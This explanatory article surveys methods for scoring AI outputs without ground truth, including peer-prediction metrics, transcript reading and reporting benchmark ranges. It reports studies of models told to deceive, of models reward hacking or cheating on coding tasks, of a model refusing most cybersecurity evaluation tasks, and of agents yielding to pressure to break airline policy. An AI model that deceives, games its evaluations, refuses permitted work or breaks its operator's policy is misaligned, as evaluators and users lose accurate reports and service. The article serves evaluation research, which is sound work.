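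Two reviews may help predict each other because they share a style or both summarise the paper. GEM therefore has GPT-4o rewrite the reviews in a standard form before scoring them. A variant, GEM-S, also conditions both probabilities on the paper's abstract, so that repeating the abstract adds little to a review's score.

Both steps helped in a test on about 180 student reviews that an instructor had graded. The rank correlation with the instructor's grades was 0.30 without either step, 0.43 with rewriting and 0.48 with both. Asking GPT-4o to grade the reviews directly gave a slightly higher correlation, 0.54.

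GEM's advantage appeared when the researchers altered the reviews. They took reviews of 300 papers from a machine-learning conference and measured how each change affected the average score, in standard deviations:

| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Delete them and have GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
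| Substitute a review based only on the abstract | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Rephrase with GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Rephrase with Llama 3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Add meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The judge was better at noticing missing sentences, but it preferred invented reviews by a model that had seen only the abstract.

The ranking of reviewers depended on which shared information the metric excluded. Several large models scored higher than the human reviewers on GEM, and on GEM-S when it excluded information in the abstract. When Xu and colleagues also excluded the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, the human reviewers came first. Xu and colleagues also warn that the metric might unfairly rank GPT-4o highest if all the comparison reviews came from GPT-4o.

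### Do two answers have the same source?

In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) use a method that doesn't need a model's word probabilities. They show a language model two answers and ask whether both came from the same source, such as the same article. The score is the share of same-source pairs the model labels "same", minus the share of different-source pairs it labels "same". This is very close to Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, with a language model used to determine what counts as a match.

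The score was tested on ten datasets of translations, summaries and peer reviews. For each dataset, GPT-4o mini answered under about 30 different instructions, some of which told it to distort the content or make little effort. The score had to separate pairs of faithful answers from pairs in which one answer was distorted or careless. Its AUROC was 0.70 to 0.77 on nine datasets, but only 0.54 on peer reviews. When GPT-4o mini judged the answers' quality instead, with extra context to compare against, its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.74 on the same nine datasets and 0.48 on peer reviews.

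Robertson and Koyejo then altered summaries of Reddit posts in four superficial ways, such as changing the case of every fifth letter or adding a string of Xs. The score's AUROC fell from 0.77 to between 0.71 and 0.76, while the judge's ranged from 0.54 to 0.67 with context and stayed close to 0.5 without it. But all four changes raised the average score, by 0.03 to 0.11, without improving the summaries. The two largest increases came from inserting short codes derived from the context. If every summary of a post received the same code, the codes were an easily obtained shared signal, like essay length.

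In theory, a model is guaranteed not to raise its score by reworking its answer without looking at the source again. But a model that still has the source can add every name and date in it, which would make its summary easier to match and worse to read. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover this, and they did not test models that deliberately maximise overlap.

### When half the models are deceptive

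*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a score similar to GEM's to detect deception. A separate model, the "expert", measures how much each participant's answer helps it predict the other participants' answers. Under this score, honesty is a stable strategy if all the models have the same beliefs about how answers are related, and approximately stable if the pool of models is large and diverse. The proofs don't cover models that collude.

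The number of deceptive participants can change whether honest answers score higher. Qiu and colleagues gave four copies of Llama-3.1-8B the same questions and told some of them to deceive. With Mistral 7B as the expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher. A much smaller expert, SmolLM-360M, still gave the honest copies higher scores when two of the four were deceptive, but its results were mixed when three were.

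Qiu and colleagues argue that small experts can work better because they can't solve the problems themselves and so rely more on the participants' answers. The table shows how well scores for individual answers correlated with whether the answers were correct:

| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
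| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations between a continuous score and right/wrong labels tend to be low, but that doesn't explain why some are negative. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones.

Size is only part of the explanation, though. In another test, each expert compared an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model. Qwen2.5-7B scored the honest copy higher on 66% to 81% of questions, depending on the model being copied, while SmolLM-360M did so on 54% to 80%. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small labelled sample and choosing the best, so their method needs some reference answers in practice.

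The correlation between topics' average scores and their average accuracy also varied by field. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Models can also rate one another's answers directly, without a peer-prediction rule. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models do this and excluded self-ratings. The average ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.90 on TruthfulQA and 0.87 on GSM8K. The ratings are relative to the group, not an absolute measure of correctness.

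### Training models to be informative

Qiu and colleagues also used peer prediction to train a model. They first lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using 120,000 pairs of answers and an expert with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. But only one of the four participants in this experiment had instructions to deceive, so they didn't test training when deceptive answers are as common as honest ones.

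*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) bases its reward on the determinant of a table of how often each combination of two models' reports occurs. It proves that a model gets the highest reward by being honest when the other model is honest, although consistently swapping the labels gets the same reward. This reward also favors graders who report essay length over honest ones. The determinant is 0.5² = 0.25 for the two who report length and 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09 for the two honest graders.

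In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer mathematics questions in turn, with the last one seeing the earlier answers. They measured how well each earlier answer predicted the final one and used the result to decide how strongly to train each model. This raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three benchmarks, without any labels. The researchers trained and tested the models on the same questions, so the gains may not carry over to new ones.

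It is also unclear how much peer prediction contributed to the gains. The published formula trains each model to repeat its own answer, most strongly when that answer predicts the final one poorly. This seems to be the opposite of rewarding informative answers. Feng and colleagues report that neither ordinary self-training nor training on majority votes explains the gains.

### Removing a known shared signal

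An evaluator who can observe the low-effort signal can correct for it. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studies human annotators who might copy their answers from a language model. The evaluator asks a language model the same questions, groups the items by the model's answer, and applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction within each group.

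Suppose the language model is right on 70% of balanced yes/no questions, and its errors are independent of honest annotators' errors. Two annotators who copy it exactly would score 0.50 under the original rule. Among the items where the model says "yes", they always answer "yes", so they agree as often on different items as on the same one and score 0. Two honest annotators who are each 80% accurate agree on 68% of these items, and their answers to two different items match 53% of the time, so they score 0.15.

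The correction works this well only if the evaluator's copy of the signal matches the one the annotators used. On two datasets of subjective labels, Zhang and colleagues found that when the annotators and the evaluator used the same language model, the correction left human answers more strongly correlated with one another than the model's answers were. This was enough to detect people who simply copied the model or guessed on some items. But the model's answers usually remained somewhat correlated, so someone who combined them with their own judgement could escape detection. Zhang and colleagues conclude that catching this kind of cheating may require checking a substantial number of answers against the truth.

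## Reading outputs and reporting what was found

An evaluator can also read some of the outputs. Reading seldom gives a precise estimate of accuracy, but it can reveal errors that leave every agreement rate unchanged. For example, Gun examined the individual cases and worked out why four models had missed the same loan limits.

Much of the recent work on reading outputs concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. A transcript is the log of one attempt. Tests of agents usually have an automatic grader, so these studies show that evaluators can correct a score by reading transcripts, even when they have a reference of some kind.

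### How to read a sample

The evaluator needs two samples. A random sample shows roughly how common a failure is. A targeted sample of suspicious outputs is more likely to contain rare failures, but it can't show how common they are. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests looking at successes that took very few steps, because the agent may have found a shortcut, and at cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones.

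They also recommend reading some transcripts from start to finish. Summaries can leave out evidence of a fault. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes an auditing tool that found 83.3% of the flaws in one benchmark without transcripts and 91.7% with them. On a second benchmark, where the tool had only summaries, they did not consistently help.

While reading, the evaluator names the types of failure. A good name describes a kind of behaviour that can appear in other outputs. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps listing the same folder. "Requests directory listing repeatedly" describes only the event, while "re-examines same ground without advancing" names a behaviour that a reader could count across many tasks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is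 necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, advise testing the finished definitions on outputs that were not used to write them.

A second reader then labels a share of the sample without seeing the first reader's labels or knowing what result the evaluator expects. Frequent disagreement usually means a definition is unclear. Two studies by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, show how a reading can be made stricter. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), staff read one randomly chosen piece of an agent's code for each of 18 tasks and checked it for five types of failure, such as missing functions or inadequate tests. The following year, METR hired maintainers of the software projects involved and did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written the code.

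The evaluator should publish examples of each failure and state how they were chosen. Otherwise readers can't tell whether an example is one of 60 random outputs or the worst of 10,000.

### Readings that changed what a score meant

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks, ten times each. According to UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, its researchers first read failed attempts at ten of the tasks. They noticed that one model, which they call B4, kept refusing, often by typing its refusal into the tool for submitting answers.

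A check of all 6,390 transcripts found that about 30% of B4's were extremely long, and that 95% of the model's messages in those were refusals. These attempts counted as failures, so the pass rate couldn't show whether B4 was able to solve the tasks.

Reading outputs can also invalidate a high score. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 attempts at nine benchmarks and used GPT-5 to search some of the transcripts for problems. They found that the standard agent for one customer-service benchmark came with example conversations taken from the test itself. They discarded all of that agent's results, which had cost about $1,000 to produce.

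The same search found eight cases in which an agent came across a task's answer online. In at least two of the three examples that Kapoor and colleagues describe, the agent decided not to use the answer, so these cases do not prove that the scores were too high. An evaluator therefore has to check whether a suspicious behaviour affected the result.

Kirgis and colleagues used model judges to look for faulty scoring in τ-Bench Airline, where an agent changes bookings for a simulated customer, and then checked the results by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty, for reasons such as ambiguous instructions or an answer key that broke the airline's own policy. Without those tasks, the share of tasks an agent solved on all five attempts, averaged across 13 agents, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

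The size of this jump is weaker evidence than it looks. The figures imply that the agents had solved only 1.6% of the excluded tasks that reliably, so removing any equally hard tasks would have raised the average just as much. The researchers had also used low success rates to decide where to look for faults. The result therefore depends on their judgement that the tasks were faulty and not merely hard. Another team had already found many of the same faults, which gives that judgement some support.

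Reading the outputs also revealed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had solved about the same share of tasks.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for review. In one review, AI agents and a researcher, who made the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, software engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and has withdrawn its earlier recommendation to use it.

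The best models pass 80.3% of these tasks. If 30% are broken, they must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the passes may be undeserved, because the tests for some tasks accept incomplete solutions. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

### How much a sample can show

One clear example is enough to prove that a failure exists. The transcript often shows how the failure happened, but not whether the agent would have succeeded without it. UK AISI could not say how many more tasks B4 would have solved if it had not refused. To find out, an evaluator would have to fix the problem and run the test again.

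A random sample also gives a rough limit on how common a failure is. If a system fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n random outputs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails on 4.9% of its outputs, a random sample of 60 has a 5% chance of containing no failures. An evaluator who reads 60 random outputs and finds no failures can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 5%. If one of the 60 is a failure, that limit rises to 7.7%.

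This calculation assumes that the reader would recognise every failure. If the reader recognises only half of them, the limit doubles:

| Random outputs read, with no failure found | Limit if the reader recognises every failure | Limit if the reader recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Reading only the outputs that an automatic search has flagged gives no upper limit on the number of cases, because the search may have missed some. Kapoor and colleagues hand-checked 31 to 49 flagged runs from each of three searches, two for failures to follow instructions and one for agents that verified their own work. They found that 87% to 100% of the flags were right, but did not measure how many cases the searches missed.

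An evaluator can estimate how many failures a search missed by reading a second random sample, drawn from the runs it did not flag. Suppose the search flags 100 of 1,000 runs, and 90 of those are real failures. If the evaluator reads 60 random runs from the other 900 and finds no failures, those 900 probably contain fewer than 44. The overall failure rate is therefore probably between 9% and about 13%.

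Using two search methods also hints at how many failures remain undetected. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compared two ways of finding runs in which a model had cheated on a task. One looked for unusually high scores, and the other used a model to read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two cases, transcript reading alone found two more, and the search for high scores alone found one more.

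If the methods miss cases independently, the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 2, or six, which is one more than the five they found together. But two methods may easily find the same obvious cases and miss the same subtle ones, in which case the true total is higher than six. METR also read every run in three groups of tasks where high scores had revealed cheating. This turned up far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced a high score.

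### What a reading assumes

Reading outputs also requires assumptions. The most important is that the reader can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, which is hardest for tasks that people delegate because they can't do them. METR warns that people may become less reliable at spotting cheating, because spotting some cases already requires knowledge of the task and close reading of the code.

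Experts can also disagree with earlier experts. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes.

To correct for good changes that maintainers reject, METR divided each AI model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval gets 50%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1. It assumes that maintainers reject good changes equally often whoever wrote them, and that they never approve a bad one. If they approved 10% of bad changes, the corrected figure would be 41%.

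The sample must also be fair. Readers who skip the longest transcripts will miss failures that occur only late in a task. The evaluator must not choose the categories to suit a conclusion, and publishing the definitions lets others recount the cases. METR, for example, counted a model as cheating when it tried to read an answer file that did not exist. A definition that required a real answer file would have produced a lower rate from the same transcripts.

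Using a model to read the outputs requires the same assumptions as using a model as a judge, including that its error rates are the same for every system. If two systems fail equally often, but the model detects 90% of the first system's failures and only 50% of the second's, the second will appear to fail just over half as often as the first.

OpenAI's audit shows that people and models can reach different judgments. In 9.4% of all the tasks, the engineers named tests that accept incomplete solutions as the main fault, but the agent review did so in only 4.1%. Agreement between two models doesn't show that they are right. In one of the searches by Kapoor and colleagues, agreement between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 was high (a kappa of 0.82), but both could have missed the same failures.

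Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. This is plausible for obvious behaviours such as refusals, but less convincing for subtle reasoning errors, which the reader may need to solve the problem to notice. Dubois and colleagues found that models reading transcripts sometimes report things that are not there, and recommend making them cite the passage so that a person can check it. For each system, a person should also read a random sample of the outputs that the model did not flag.

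Even careful readers miss errors. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined only public files and found errors in several agent leaderboards, including the one built by Kapoor and colleagues. That leaderboard's maintainers reproduced three of the errors and added disclosures within five weeks.

### The case for a flawed score

Reading transcripts is slow. Many of UK AISI's had more than 10,000 words, so reading 60 of them at 250 words a minute would take about 40 hours. Comparing nine models, with 60 transcripts from each, would take each reader nine working weeks. UK AISI paid only about £30 to have a model check 90 transcripts for one type of statement.

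Reading a small sample of outputs is also a poor way to compare systems. If a reader finds three failures in 60 outputs from one system and nine in 60 from another, the difference could still be due to chance. An automatic score can cover thousands of outputs, treats every system the same way and gives the same result when repeated. If its errors affect all the systems equally, it may rank them correctly even if it is wrong about each one's accuracy.

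It is also easy to select outputs that support one view of a system. A critic can publish its five worst outputs, and its developer can reply with its five best. Dubois and colleagues say that evaluators should base conclusions on systematic counts and use examples to illustrate those conclusions.

Some people also object that only results matter, so a success by an unexpected method still counts. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, where the same shortcut may not exist. The objection is stronger when the decision concerns a single task that will never change.

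A flawed score with clearly stated limits can be more useful than reading the outputs, especially for choosing among many systems or tracking large changes over time. METR takes a similar view of its own results. It advises people to treat a benchmark as one piece of evidence about how useful a model is, not to stop comparing models on benchmarks.

### When to withhold the number

Whether to publish a single number depends on the decision it will inform. The evaluator should recompute the score under each plausible violation of its assumptions. If every result leads to the same decision, the evaluator can report the number along with its range. If the results lead to different decisions, the evaluator should report the range and its interpretation without the single number.

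Suppose a developer will release a model only if it answers at least 75% of questions correctly. The model is compared with two others on yes/no questions, and each pair of models agrees on 68% of them. This implies an accuracy of 80% if the models' errors are independent, but 70% if the error correlation is 0.24. Only the first estimate meets the threshold, so reporting "80%" alone would hide that the release decision depends on assuming independent errors.

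The recalculation also shows what the developer needs to find out. Using the earlier formula for two equally accurate models, the accuracy is exactly 75% when

2 × 0.25 × 0.75 × (1 − r) = 0.32

which gives an error correlation r of about 0.15. The model passes if the correlation is lower and fails if it is higher. The pairs of judges that Kohli measured all had correlations of at least 0.16. They were doing a different task, but this is a reason to doubt the 80%.

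Suppose an expert reads 60 random answers and finds that 48 are right. The 95% interval for the accuracy is 68% to 88%, so the reading doesn't settle the question either. But the expert may find that nine of the 12 errors came from misreading the same kind of question. The developer could then report an accuracy of 70% to 80%, depending on how often the models share errors, along with the count from the reading and examples of the common mistake. Users would then know which questions to avoid, and the developer would know what to fix.

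Settling the question would take more labels. If the true accuracy is 80%, the developer needs about 250 random answers with trusted labels to get a confidence interval that stays above 75%. If the true accuracy is 77%, the developer needs about 1,700. Using human labels to correct a good judge's scores could reduce these numbers somewhat.

With a different threshold, the same score would be precise enough to decide whether the model passes. If the developer required 65%, the model would pass anywhere in the range, and if the developer required 85%, it would fail.

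The rule can be abused, because a wide enough range crosses any threshold. In the example, a correlation of 0.36 would bring the accuracy down to 50%. The evaluator should therefore decide which violations are plausible before seeing the score, preferably using measurements from a similar task. The developer should also decide in advance what to do if the evaluator withholds the number. If releasing a bad model would be much worse than a delay, waiting for more labels is the sensible default.

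METR's study of code changes shows how this works with a real result. METR compared the maintainers' approval rate with the pass rate from the benchmark's automatic tests, then repeated the comparison under other assumptions:

| Version of the analysis | How far approval is below the test score (points) | How much more slowly approval is rising (points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 24.2 | 9.6 |
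| No adjustment for the 68% | 34.9 | 15.5 |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 | 4.1 |
| Only the project scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 |
| Only the project Sphinx | 23.3 | 21.4 |

The first column stays well above zero in every version, so these choices do not affect the conclusion that the tests overstate how much of the code the maintainers would accept. The second column changes sign, and most of its values are very uncertain. METR therefore calls the evidence for a difference in level strong and the evidence for a difference in the rate of improvement only suggestive.
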